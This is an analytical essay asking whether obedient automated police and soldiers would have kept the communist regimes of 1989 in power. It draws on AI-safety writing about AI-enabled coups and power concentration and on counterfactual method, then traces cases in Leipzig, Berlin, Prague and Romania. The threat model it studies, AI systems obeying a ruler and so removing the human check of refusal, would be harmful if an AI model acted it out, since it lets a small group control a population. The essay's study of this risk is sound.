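# Would automated enforcement have saved the communist regimes in 1989?

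## What happened in 1989 and what the question asks

The revolutions of 1989 ended communist rule in six Eastern European countries: Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania. In each, one party had governed since the late 1940s, run most of the economy and allowed no legal opposition. All six belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The Soviet Union had used troops to keep its allies in line in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

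These governments had armies, police forces and secret police far stronger than the protesters, but in five of the six countries the leadership gave up without a sustained attempt to use them. Would the governments have survived if their police and soldiers had been machines that could not refuse an order?

The changes began in Poland, where the government negotiated with the banned trade union Solidarity at the Round Table from February to April 1989. In the partly free election that June, Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister on 24 August, the first non-communist to head a government in the Soviet bloc in about four decades.

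In Hungary, reformers inside the ruling party led the changes. They opened talks with the opposition in June, and on 7 October the party dissolved itself and took a new name. Hungary stopped calling itself a people's republic on 23 October and held free elections in March and April 1990.

In September, East Germans began leaving in large numbers through Hungary's open border. Demonstrations at home, the largest in Leipzig, grew until the party dropped its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November after a muddled official announcement, and the party lost a free election on 18 March 1990.

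In Bulgaria, change began at the top on 10 November, when senior colleagues forced out Todor Zhivkov, who had led the party since 1954. The party gave up its constitutional monopoly early in 1990 and won the first free election that June under a new name, so its monopoly ended some time before it left office.

In Czechoslovakia, riot police beat student marchers in Prague on 17 November. Protests grew to hundreds of thousands of people within days, and the party leadership resigned on 24 November. A government with a non-communist majority took office on 10 December, and on 29 December parliament elected Václav Havel, a playwright who had been in prison that spring, as president.

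Romania was the exception. Nicolae Ceaușescu, party leader since 1965, ordered his forces to fire, and they did so in the city of Timișoara on 17 December. On 22 December the army changed sides in Bucharest and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. Soldiers shot him and his wife on Christmas Day after a trial of about an hour.

### Who held the guns

These states had five kinds of armed force. The army was usually the largest, and most of its soldiers were young conscripts who would return after a year and a half or two years to the towns where people were protesting. The police included riot units, which were usually the first to face a crowd. Poland's ZOMO was the best known of these. The secret police watched people, recruited informers and made arrests. Romania's secret police were the Securitate. East Germany's were the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, which had about 91,000 full-time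 staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million.

Border troops were there to keep people in as much as to keep anyone out. East German guards shot dead a young man, Chris Gueffroy, at the Berlin Wall as late as February 1989. Several ruling parties also had their own militias, such as the Combat Groups of the Working Class in East Germany and the People's Militia in Czechoslovakia. Their members were factory and office workers who trained part-time and took orders from the party.

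An enforcer is anyone in these bodies whose job is to apply force for the regime. Refusal is any failure by an enforcer to carry out an order, from not turning up for duty to changing sides. An order to clear a square had to pass from a party leader to a minister, then to a commander, and then to several thousand people with truncheons or rifles, and it could fail at any of those points.

### The check that machines would remove

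Several writers on artificial intelligence now base an argument on that dependence on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize a state. It argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers for military power, on officials for administration and on a broad workforce for economic output, which spreads some power through society whatever the constitution provides. People in those jobs sometimes refuse to cooperate. The study's examples include soldiers who will not take part in coups and the American officials who resigned in the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973 rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems that did the same jobs and answered to one person would remove that obstacle.

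*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how human security forces tie a government to the population. If a government does too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, it risks that they will overthrow it or stand by while others do. Enforcers also have discretion over particular orders, both as organisations and as individuals. Automation weakens both restraints, and it brings surveillance that might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government.

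*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes the same reasoning in a long list of dangers from rapid technical progress. Dictators now need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can desert. A dictator with a police force and army of drones and robots would not need them for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could store a copy of a loyal system and keep replacing its machines from that copy, so loyalty would not wear away over the years as it can among human followers.

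The idea predates the AI systems that have made it topical. In March 2016, on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, the researcher Heather Roff started from the political science theory that leaders stay in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support they need. She argued that because autonomous weapons need no pay, goods or status, a leader who had them could frighten the coalition into line instead of rewarding it.

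Roff also considered two reasons this might fail. The first is that people still staff the ministries and party offices, and they will want something in return for their support. She grants this, but answers that every system of terror so far has relied on people, so the past is a poor guide to one that does not. The second is that people eventually rise against permanent terror. She is more guarded here, and says a leader may survive, depending on the type of regime, its technology, its access to free resources and the foreign aid it receives. This reservation is the part of her post most relevant to Eastern Europe, because by 1989 several governments there were running short of money and foreign support.

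All these writers suppose that the machines would obey the ruler, though Forethought does not take this for granted. It expects public pressure for AI systems that follow the law and ethical norms, and it suggests a possible hard rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Putting down an uprising would then still depend on human soldiers, who can refuse. A one-party state in 1989 would have had little reason to adopt such a rule. Even law-abiding states would probably resist weapons that can refuse orders, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, because armies want machines that extend their will. It is therefore fair to assume obedient machines in a thought experiment about Honecker or Ceaușescu.

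None of the three works from 2025 applies the argument to 1989. They are about the future, and Forethought is concerned mostly with people who seize power, whereas the communist leaders already had it and needed to keep it. An opinion article, the Libertarian Institute's *The Synthetic Killers of Tomorrow's Tyranny* (2023), comes closest. It opens with Ceaușescu being killed by soldiers who had served him and considers what might have happened if he had possessed such technology. Applying the general argument to the six countries is therefore an inference. How far it holds depends on facts about 1989 that the argument does not cover, such as whether anyone gave the enforcers an order they could have refused.

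### A narrow case and a wide case

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to police, guard and kill on the orders of whoever controls them. Who controls them matters because Zhivkov, for example, was removed by his own colleagues. Machines controlled by the Politburo, the party's inner ruling committee, would not have helped him, though machines he controlled personally might have.

The question has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, machines replace only police, soldiers and guards, so the people who drive the trains, dig the coal and run the ministries can still strike. In the wide version, machines also replace most workers and officials, so strikes lose much of their force and the state no longer depends on its citizens' labour. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours stresses this last point in its profile *Extreme power concentration*, arguing that governments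 have a selfish reason to look after people who work and pay taxes, and that automation could remove that reason.

The everyday version of the question, in which robot soldiers replace human ones, is the narrow case. Much of the literature is about something closer to the wide case. Forethought's warning that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely depends on the assumption that AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and administration, and that robots can do manual work. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the warning to a Czechoslovakia with robot riot police and human railway workers.

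Enforcement could also be partly automated. A reader who commented on Roff's post at Duck of Minerva suggested that riot-control robots might still need a good deal of human supervision but would help a regime anyway. The operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and digital records would make them easier to monitor. They could work unarmed in a handful of buildings, controlled by a few armed loyalists. Robots also have less need to protect themselves than police officers do, so a regime could use less lethal force and give the opposition fewer martyrs. A crackdown could still fail if people refused orders, but a much smaller group would have to refuse.

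Something like this partial version already exists on the battlefield. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a National Guard brigade sent ground vehicles with machine-gun turrets, drones carrying grenades and rifles, and exploding drones against Russian positions. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the field. Soldiers piloted them remotely, though, so each machine still depended on a person who could have refused to operate it. Most such systems need a constant wireless link, which jamming can cut. Both sides now also use fibre-optic cables instead, but these limit how far and how freely a machine can move. Both armies have fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers, but full autonomy is only beginning to affect strategy.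 Severini thinks desertion and mutiny will no longer be problems once robots predominate.

His evidence comes from war, which is different from policing a crowd. A machine can storm a trench even if it cannot arrest someone alive or clear ten thousand unarmed people from a square without a massacre. Machines have made more progress in monitoring people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI already does video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection. The thought experiment therefore assumes automated enforcers better than any now in service.

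### What a regime needs to survive mass protest

Assuming the regimes had such machines settles only whether their enforcers would have obeyed. A government facing mass protest also needs other things, and whether machines would have supplied them is a separate question for each of the six countries.

Someone at the top has to order the use of force, and keep ordering it if the crowds come back. The enforcers then have to carry out the order, and this step changes most in the narrow case. Force, or the fear of it, must also keep enough people at home for the government to function. Obedient machines may help with this, but shootings can bring people out as well as drive them away.

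A small state in an alliance needs its protector's backing or must be able to survive without it. For these governments, that backing was the Soviet guarantee, the expectation that Moscow would use its own troops to keep an allied communist government in power. The state must also cover its expenses, which included paying for Western imports and loans in hard currency, money such as dollars and West German marks that foreign sellers and banks would accept. A communist state had to earn this currency through exports or borrow it. Finally, the party elite, the few thousand leading officials in each country, must still want power enough to accept the consequences they would face for keeping it by force.

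## How to test a what-if about history

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Many historians distrust such claims, and A. J. P. Taylor held that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that political scientists who explain single events rely on them all the time, usually without admitting it. For example, the claim that the army's change of sides brought down Ceaușescu implies that he would have lasted longer if the army had stayed loyal. According to Fearon, the only other way to test such a causal claim is to find real cases that resemble this one but lack the supposed cause.

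Fearon also asks analysts to name the alternative outcome they are comparing with the real one, and he includes the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe among the events that people explain without doing this. Here the alternative needs a date, because a government that automated enforcement kept in power through the winter of 1989 might still have fallen in 1991. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, discusses a similar case from 1588. Two historians of the Spanish Armada think that Spain could have landed an army and conquered England, but that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon under Philip II's weaker successor. Lebow calls later developments of this kind, which can return history to its old course, "second-order counterfactuals".

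### Changing as little as possible

The best-known rules come from the political scientists Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. They ask that a counterfactual state its cause and effect clearly, fit the other facts it relies on and change as little of the historical record as possible. It should also agree with accepted theory and known statistical patterns, and suggest predictions that someone could test elsewhere. Lebow kept most of these rules but doubted the one about accepted theory, because he thinks international relations has none. He added tests for the side effects of the imagined change and later wrote a book on the method, *Forbidden Fruit* (2010).

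The preference for small changes goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Lebow illustrates it with the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. The Archduke's car stopped in front of his assassin after the procession took a wrong turn, so to imagine him surviving, we only have to imagine that the driver kept to the route. Similarly, anyone who wants to study the end of the Cold War without Ronald Reagan should imagine that the bullet that hit him in 1981 struck a few millimetres away, because having him lose the 1980 election would change much more of history.

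A what-if that changes only a small detail can still be a poor one if nothing in the situation would have produced that change. Lebow objects to the old speculation that Roman history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been uglier, because there is no particular reason it should have been.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash offered a what-if that meets these standards in The New York Review of Books in November 2009. He wrote that if Mikhail Gorbachev or a different Soviet leader had chosen to back repression in East Germany, the state could have survived for many years, poor and in debt. This requires only one different decision by a few people in Moscow, whose predecessors had made such decisions three times. It is a much smaller change than putting robot police in Leipzig, which would require a different history of technology.

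### Could East Germany have built the machines?

The size of the imagined change matters mainly because of the other changes it would bring. Cotenability is the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with everything else held fixed. Fearon, who took the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, argues that a critic cannot dismiss a counterfactual merely by showing that the change could not have happened. The critic has to show that it would have brought other changes, and that these would have affected the outcome.

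The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He reasoned in part that people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to make cars would almost certainly have made railways too.

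The same objection applies to East Germany. From 1977 its leaders spent billions of marks on developing microelectronics, partly because Western export controls kept the best equipment out of reach. In September 1988 the Carl Zeiss works in Jena presented Honecker with samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the party press celebrated it. Japanese firms had been selling such chips for about two years, and the East German one never reached mass production. In October 1989 state planners reported that the country's microelectronic products cost several times the international level, and that subsidies for their use and export came to more than three billion marks a year. It would take about 8,000 one-megabit chips to provide one gigabyte of memory, and a machine that could recognise faces and move through a crowd would need several gigabytes.

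An East Germany that could build such machines in 1989 would therefore have been the most advanced electronics producer in the world. It could have sold its products for hard currency, and would probably have had less debt and fewer citizens trying to leave. If that state had survived, nobody could tell whether obedient police or prosperity had saved it.

Other ways of supplying the machines have similar problems. If the Soviet Union had built them, it would have needed much less Western help to modernise its economy, and according to Garton Ash, Gorbachev would not support repression in East Germany because he hoped for that help. If East Germany had bought them from the West, it would have needed even more foreign currency, which it already lacked, and Western governments would have had to drop their export controls.

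### Granting the machines anyway

We can avoid this problem by supposing that the machines simply exist, with no history behind them. Lebow defends the use of such implausible what-ifs, which he calls "miracle" counterfactuals, a term he takes from Fearon. His main example is the political scientist John Mueller's argument that the superpowers would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons. Nobody can write a believable history in which physicists never discover how to make the bomb, but imagining its absence still helps us ask what it contributed. Imagining that Honecker had obedient machines does the same for human obedience. It provides evidence about what enforcers' refusal to obey, or the fear of it, contributed in 1989, but it doesn't describe a past that might have happened.

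Even when a what-if starts with a miracle, the analyst has to follow its effects. Lebow criticises Mueller for imagining a world without nuclear weapons that still includes the Cuban missile crisis, although Khrushchev would have had little reason to send conventionally armed missiles to Cuba. For 1989, the number of such effects depends on when the automated enforcement machines arrive.

Suppose the machines appear in the autumn of 1989, already working and controlled by each party's leader. Everything else is as it was, including the debts, the Soviet leadership and the people already in the streets. This is the cleaner test of whether refusal mattered. But nobody has seen the machines in action, so protesters might not fear them at first, and elderly leaders might hesitate to trust them.

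If the machines had arrived in 1980, they would have had nine years to change other things. Poland's government could have used them against Solidarity within weeks of the union's founding. Conscripts and secret policemen could have gone to work in factories. The opposition would have had time to learn the machines' limits, and ambitious members of each Politburo would have had time to compete for control of them. The crisis of 1989 might have come sooner or not at all.

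Lebow describes the same difficulty in a popular what-if about Richard Nixon. The claim is that if Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a President Nixon would probably have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and there might then have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Likewise, if the regimes had had the machines in 1980, the crisis the machines are supposed to resolve could have been prevented. The autumn of 1989 is therefore the better starting point, and the earlier date is worth raising only where it would change the answer.

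*The Great Terror on Steroids*, a 2025 article in a Frontiers journal, is the closest published example of this kind of exercise. It covers Stalin's mass arrests and executions between 1936 and 1938, especially those of supposed Trotskyists in the Communist Party. In its scenario, Stalin's officials receive a finished AI system in July 1936, but not the computers and industry needed to create one. The system resembles present-day software that estimates a person's risk of committing a crime. Its developers would have trained it on the files of communists around the world, each labeled "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" according to how that person had behaved in a crisis.

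The article then describes gains and losses from the organisers' point of view. The system could have screened every member and former member of the party. It would have made most interrogations unnecessary, which would have reduced the forced confessions that produced ever more names, so there would probably have been less terror overall. But it would have learned from files that contained lies and from foreign parties whose members had never lived through Soviet collectivisation. Officials could not have explained its choices to a suspicious Stalin, and enemies might have tampered with the data. Many of its victims would still have been innocent by any standard.

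The article conjectures that Stalin's leadership would probably have preferred the purge as it happened to one carried out by machines. The real purge forced party members to watch and denounce each other, and it left survivors complicit in the crimes and grateful to the leader. An automated purge would not have had these effects. The evidence for the leadership's preference is thin, but the same point may apply to 1989. Secret policemen and party militiamen had their own reasons to keep the regime in power, because they had served it and might have to answer for that. A leader who replaced them with machines would have gained obedience but lost some of the people with the most to fear from a change of government.

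### Several causes at once

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would produce the outcome by itself. Most causes that historians discuss are neither. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the example of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary, because an overturned stove could have burned the house down. But it was a needed part of one set of conditions that together were sufficient, and Mackie argued that this is often what people mean by a cause.

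Soldiers' refusal to shoot may have been a cause of this kind. It could bring down a government when combined with large crowds and a leader's order to fire, but a government whose soldiers obeyed could still fall in another way, such as by running out of money.

Overdetermination is the presence of several causes, each enough to produce the outcome alone. Suppose three independent causes have chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of being present, and any one of them is enough to bring the government down. The government survives only if all three are absent, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.12, so the chance of collapse is 0.88. Removing the first and most likely cause lowers the chance of collapse only to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.70.

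If collapse needs all three causes together, its chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is again 0.12, and removing any one cause makes that chance zero. Mackie's kind of cause lies between these extremes. Suppose the government falls if the first two causes occur together or if the third occurs alone.

| What brings the government down | Chance of collapse | Chance after removing the first cause |
|---|---|---|
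| Any one of the three causes | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The first two together, or the third alone | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| All three together | 0.12 | 0 |

The governments of 1989 did fall, which changes the calculation again. Where any one cause is enough, a government that fell had a chance of 0.70 ÷ 0.88, or about 80 per cent, of falling even without the first cause. Obedient machines would therefore have saved about one in five of the governments that collapsed if refusal was one of several sufficient causes, but all of them if it was a necessary part of the only route to collapse. These numbers are invented, and a real answer depends on finding out which pattern each country fits.

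The same arithmetic applies to a regime's survival, which depends on several things going right. Suppose that enforcers have an even chance of obeying, and that each of the other five requirements (an order, deterrence, foreign backing, money and the elite's will to rule) has a chance of 0.8. The regime's chance of survival is then about 0.16. Machines that always obey would double this, but only to 0.33. This calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, which is doubtful. Leaders may have held back because they feared that their troops would refuse, and in that case machines would also make the order more likely. If the order became certain, the chance of survival would rise to 0.41.

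Showing that machines would have saved a government also doesn't prove that refusal to obey orders caused its fall. Robots might have rescued a leader whose police were perfectly obedient, for instance by making him confident enough to use force. Fearon warns that many things can be necessary for an event without usefully counting as causes of it.

### Hindsight

People who judge which causes were sufficient already know how 1989 ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know an outcome have trouble remembering that they were once unsure of it. Lebow notes that various scholars came to describe the peaceful end of the Cold War as nearly inevitable, using theories that had not predicted it. Hindsight therefore makes it easy to call the revolutions overdetermined just because they happened.

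Garton Ash finds the same tendency in the books published for the twentieth anniversary of 1989. A violent crackdown on the Chinese model seemed a real possibility at the time but later came to look impossible. He praises the historian Mary Elise Sarotte for showing how uncertain the outcome was. In Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities had assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and Stasi men and had told hospitals to prepare beds. Garton Ash is much more critical of the historian Stephen Kotkin, who compared East Germany to a fraudulent investment scheme that collapsed in a bank run. He replies that states can live with large debts for a long time, and he distrusts any author who singles out one element as the key.

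Philip Tetlock, who edited the 1996 volume with Belkin, has tested how experts handle such questions. He and Lebow asked foreign-policy specialists when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the specialists saw considerably more room for chance when they answered the second. In another experiment, one group only judged how inevitable the outcome was. A second group also read about three moments at which the crisis might have turned, and a third read arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more the experts had read, the less inevitable the outcome seemed to them.

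Tetlock found that experts on Soviet history also use near misses to protect their views. In the late 1980s he collected forecasts from specialists, many of whom expected the Communist Party to stay in power. After the Soviet Union broke up, those who had been wrong tended to stress how close the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had come to succeeding. They were much less willing to accept near misses that counted against their theories. Experts on the left were also more willing than those on the right to believe that Soviet communism would have been more humane without Stalin.

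These results give two reasons to be careful when imagining robots in Leipzig. People who already believe that the regimes were doomed, or that force would have saved them, can easily imagine a story that agrees. A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although each added step makes it less likely. Lebow calculates that a chain of five steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of only about 3 per cent. He adds that this makes one particular alternative unlikely but does not show that the real outcome was bound to happen, since many other alternatives were possible.

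## When soldiers and police obeyed in 1989, and when they refused

Soldiers and police carried out orders to use force in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania in autumn 1989, although accounts of that year often feature those who would not fire on their fellow citizens. They beat protesters in all three countries, and in Romania they shot dead well over a hundred people before Ceaușescu fled. Bulgarian police and troops had also obeyed in May, when they put down mass protests by the country's Turkish minority and killed several people. But in the autumn no leader in Poland, Hungary or Bulgaria ordered soldiers or police to crush a mass protest, so they had no such order to refuse.

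Automated enforcement would have changed events only where soldiers or police refused an order, or where someone withheld an order because he expected them to refuse. Finding those cases requires tracing each order from the person who gave it to the people who were supposed to carry it out.

### East Berlin, 7 and 8 October

East Germany celebrated its fortieth anniversary on 7 October with Gorbachev as a guest. The same day, riot police broke up demonstrations in Leipzig, Potsdam, Dresden and East Berlin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises*. In East Berlin the police and the Stasi continued the crackdown through the next night, mainly around the Gethsemane Church in Prenzlauer Berg. They beat protesters and passers-by and detained roughly a thousand people, many of whom later described standing for hours facing a wall. The Leipzig historian Hartmut Zwahr titled his chapter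 on those two days in East Berlin "state terror".

Many of the riot police were conscripts, the enforcers a regime has most reason to doubt. They obeyed, but they used truncheons and water cannon against crowds that mostly numbered in the hundreds or low thousands. In Plauen, a small town near the Czechoslovak border, well over 10,000 people came out on 7 October, and the police eventually drew back.

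### Leipzig, 9 October

The next Monday march in Leipzig was due two days later. Many accounts trace the authorities' plans for it to order 8/89, which Honecker issued on 26 September as chairman of the National Defence Council, the committee in charge of the armed forces. Schneider (1990) wrote in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* that this order was still in force in the city, and quoted its instruction that "riots" were "to be prevented from the start". General Fritz Streletz, the council's secretary, who drafted the order, disagreed, writing in *Die militärische Führung der DDR handelte besonnen* (2015) that it concerned only Berlin and the anniversary celebrations.

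In *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle traces the sentence about riots to a different document, a telegram that Honecker sent to the party's district leaders on 8 October. Stasi-Mediathek's *Fernschreiben des Generalsekretärs Honecker an die SED-Bezirksleitungen* confirms that he sent them such instructions that morning. The Leipzig authorities therefore had orders from Honecker to stop the protests, probably in the telegram and not in order 8/89. The disputed sentence does not mention firearms.

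On the same day, the Stasi minister, Erich Mielke, put his whole ministry on full alert. He told his staff to carry their pistols at all times and to keep reserves ready for "offensive measures" against gatherings.

The Leipzig police chief, Major General Gerhard Straßenburg, wrote a plan, which the interior ministry approved on 6 October. About 8,000 men, including police, Stasi combat units, army companies and factory militia, were to keep people from gathering. Another 5,000 party members and state employees were to mingle with the crowd and argue with it. If a march formed anyway, the armed units were to split it, surround each part and arrest the "ringleaders".

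According to Schneider, the police had helmets, shields, tear gas, dogs and pistols, and armoured trucks that could clear barricades stood ready with their ammunition loaded. The drivers carried submachine guns with sixty rounds each. Of the 3,000 police, 1,200 came from other districts, Halle and Neubrandenburg. Managers warned workers to stay out of the centre after four o'clock, and mothers had to collect their children from nurseries there by three.

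Schneider also reports emergency beds and thousands of extra units of blood in the hospitals, and Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989* mentions cleared wards and staff called in for the night. Streletz denies some of the more dramatic stories, including tanks outside the city, body bags in a public hall and heart surgeons practising on gunshot wounds. He is an interested party, since a German court later jailed him for his part in the killings at the border, but hospitals could have cleared beds even if his denials are true.

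#### The militia stays at home

The first disobedience came before the march began. On 6 October the local newspaper had printed a letter in the name of a militia commander, promising to defend what the workers had built, "with weapon in hand" if necessary. The online account *9 October in Leipzig* describes the letter as written to order. Three days later only one militia battalion turned up at full strength. In five other militia units, each nominally of about a hundred men, between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of the members turned up. Hertle writes that half the men had stayed at home or changed sides.

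This is the clearest evidence of refusal in Leipzig, but it concerns part-time soldiers from the city's own factories. The regular police and the Stasi units took up their positions. On 10 October, however, the political department of the Leipzig police reported that most officers thought police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

#### Hackenberg and Krenz

At five o'clock thousands of people attended prayers in four churches while others filled the streets outside. A television line carried silent live pictures to the interior ministry in Berlin. It seemed to officials watching there that tens of thousands of people arrived from every direction within 15 minutes. Between 6.15 and 6.30 more than 70,000 began moving slowly around the ring road.

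At 6.35 Straßenburg asked the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, for a decision, and Dickel agreed that the forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. The ministry's chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Wagner, later said there was no way to push such a mass of people off the road. Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the district party in its leader's absence, then ordered his forces to act only if the marchers attacked them or public buildings. The marchers attacked no one and walked past the local Stasi headquarters, which earlier marchers had not dared to do (BBC, *East Germany 1989*).

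Hackenberg also telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether the police should still break up the march at the main railway station, as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station. Krenz's supporters later claimed that he had personally prevented an attack. The conductor Kurt Masur, one of six prominent citizens who had issued an appeal for calm that afternoon, said that Krenz gave his instructions only after the march had begun, and the Los Angeles Times reports that communist officials confirmed this. Hertle's timetable supports Masur and shows that Krenz approved a decision Straßenburg, Dickel and Hackenberg had already made.

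#### Was there an order to shoot?

Schneider wrote in 1990 that it was still unclear whether a special order to shoot existed for that day. Streletz says nobody gave one. Hertle's detailed account of the police plan describes encirclement and arrests, though he adds that the authorities openly threatened to use weapons to keep people away. The evidence thus points to a plan for mass beatings and arrests by men carrying loaded weapons.

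In his defence, Streletz cites order 9/89, which he drafted for Honecker on 13 October, ahead of the next march. It allowed police to act only if demonstrators used violence, and it banned firearms at demonstrations. But Honecker issued it four days after the march of 9 October, and there would have been less need for it if a general ban had already existed. Streletz's memory of these orders is also imperfect. He recalls order 11/89, of 3 November, as covering Berlin, but the heading of Chronik der Mauer's *NVR-Befehl Nr. 11/89* (1989) refers to the districts outside Berlin.

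The historian Franka Maubach takes the danger seriously and opens *Unwahrscheinliches Glück* with an imagined end to the march, in which armed units charge out of the side streets, surround small groups and start firing. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the evening as a choice between following China's example and taking Soviet advice against force. That may explain why no order to attack came from Berlin, but in Hertle's account the local commanders gave way because the crowd was so large.

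On 6 October police planners expected up to 50,000 marchers, so the real number exceeded their highest estimate by less than half. The size of the march may also have served as an excuse. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a study of Russia in 2017 and 2018, argues that officials who disagree with a regime defy its orders when they can blame the result on an uncontrollable protest. It finds statistical support for this in Russian records. Hackenberg was in a good position to do the same, and three of his colleagues in the district leadership had signed the appeal for calm. Hertle's account does not settle whether Hackenberg wanted the march to go ahead or only saw that he could not stop it.

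When Berlin sent no orders, the human units did not act, because no officer would begin such an operation on his own authority. Machines stationed in the side streets with the plan of 6 October as their instructions might have carried it out unless someone cancelled it. Dickel or Hackenberg could still have done so, and might well have, since both men gave way when they saw the crowd. But they would have had one less reason to cancel it, because machines do not need protecting as police officers do.

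### Bornholmer Strasse, 9 November

A month later a single officer opened the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, a Stasi lieutenant colonel, was in charge of passport control that night at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing. On the evening news he saw Günter Schabowski, the party's Berlin leader, announce that East Germans could travel to the West, effective immediately. People soon gathered at the barrier, but Jäger's rules still required them to have a passport and a visa.

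Jäger repeatedly telephoned his superior, Colonel Rudi Ziegenhorn, who only told him to send people home. Later that evening Jäger got permission to let the loudest people out, with a stamp across their passport photographs meant to stop them from returning. This only encouraged the others. Jäger later said he overheard a senior officer on the line ask whether he was capable of judging the situation or just a coward. At about half past eleven, with thousands of people pressing against the gate, he told Ziegenhorn that he was ending the checks, and his men raised the barrier.

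Several people departed from their instructions before Jäger did. Streletz writes that four colonels from the Stasi and the interior ministry had orders that morning to draft a rule on permanent emigration only, and that they added private visits on their own initiative. The rule was meant to take effect at 4 a.m. the next day, but Schabowski did not know this. Party leaders later claimed they had opened the border on purpose, and others suspected a deliberate attempt to rob the opposition of its revolution. Hertle calls these stories legends in a later paper on the fall of the Wall.

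The guards also had instructions not to shoot. In April 1989 the leadership orally suspended the use of firearms at the border because it feared for the country's reputation, as Stasi-Mediathek's *Befehl an die Grenztruppen über das Aussetzen des Schusswaffengebrauchs* explains. Krenz passed on Honecker's reasoning that if the defence minister denied there was an order to shoot, nobody could shoot at the border without making him a liar.

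Machines that followed the standing rules on 9 November would therefore have kept the barrier closed and held their fire while the crowd grew. People at the front might have been crushed, or the crowd might have climbed over. Machines that treated a Politburo member's statement on television as a valid order would have opened the gate four hours before Jäger did. Even if the barrier had stayed closed all night, East Germans could have applied for exit visas the next morning under the new rule, so Jäger's decision determined how and when the border opened more than whether it would.

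### Prague, 17 November

Czechoslovakia's police obeyed orders. On 17 November about 15,000 people, most of them students, marched in Prague to mark fifty years since the Nazis closed the Czech universities. The organisers had official permission for the first part of the route. When part of the crowd went on towards Wenceslas Square, riot police blocked National Avenue in front of the marchers and then behind them, trapping about 2,000 people.

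The marchers sat down, sang and offered flowers to the police. Riot police, helped by a special interior ministry unit in red berets, beat them and then left only a narrow way out between two lines of men with truncheons. Nobody died, though a false report of a student's death spread the next day. A commission of doctors later counted 568 injured. Who had approved the violence remained in dispute, but the evidence does not suggest that many police held back.

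A larger operation would have needed other forces. On 21 November the party began bringing several thousand members of the People's Militia to Prague from other regions, but soon sent them home. The defence minister, Milán Václavík, had the army ready, but the party leadership chose not to use it. Because the soldiers never received an order to act, it is unknown whether they would have obeyed.

### Romania

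Ceaușescu did give the order to fire. Protests began in Timișoara, in western Romania, when the authorities tried to evict László Tőkés, an ethnic Hungarian pastor. On 17 December Ceaușescu berated his defence minister, Vasile Milea, and the heads of the police and the Securitate for sending men out without live ammunition. They gave way, and that evening soldiers, police and Securitate men fired on the crowds, killing about 60 people within two days. Securitate men and police then took about 40 of the bodies to Bucharest and had them cremated to hide the death toll.

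The firing did not end the protests. On 20 December tens of thousands of workers marched out of Timișoara's factories, and commanders pulled the troops back to barracks. Some soldiers had already begun to talk with the protesters. The next day a rally that Ceaușescu had called in Bucharest turned against him on live television. Enough of his forces still obeyed that night to clear the centre of the capital, and they killed about 50 people near University Square.

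That changed on the morning of 22 December. State radio announced that Milea was a traitor and had killed himself. Many soldiers took this to mean that the regime had murdered him. Ceaușescu put General Victor Stănculescu in charge of the army. Stănculescu had helped direct the repression in Timișoara, but the night before he had asked hospital doctors to put his healthy leg in plaster so that he would not have to take part in any more of it. He ordered the units around the party headquarters back to barracks. The crowd broke in, and Ceaușescu's helicopter left the roof shortly after noon.

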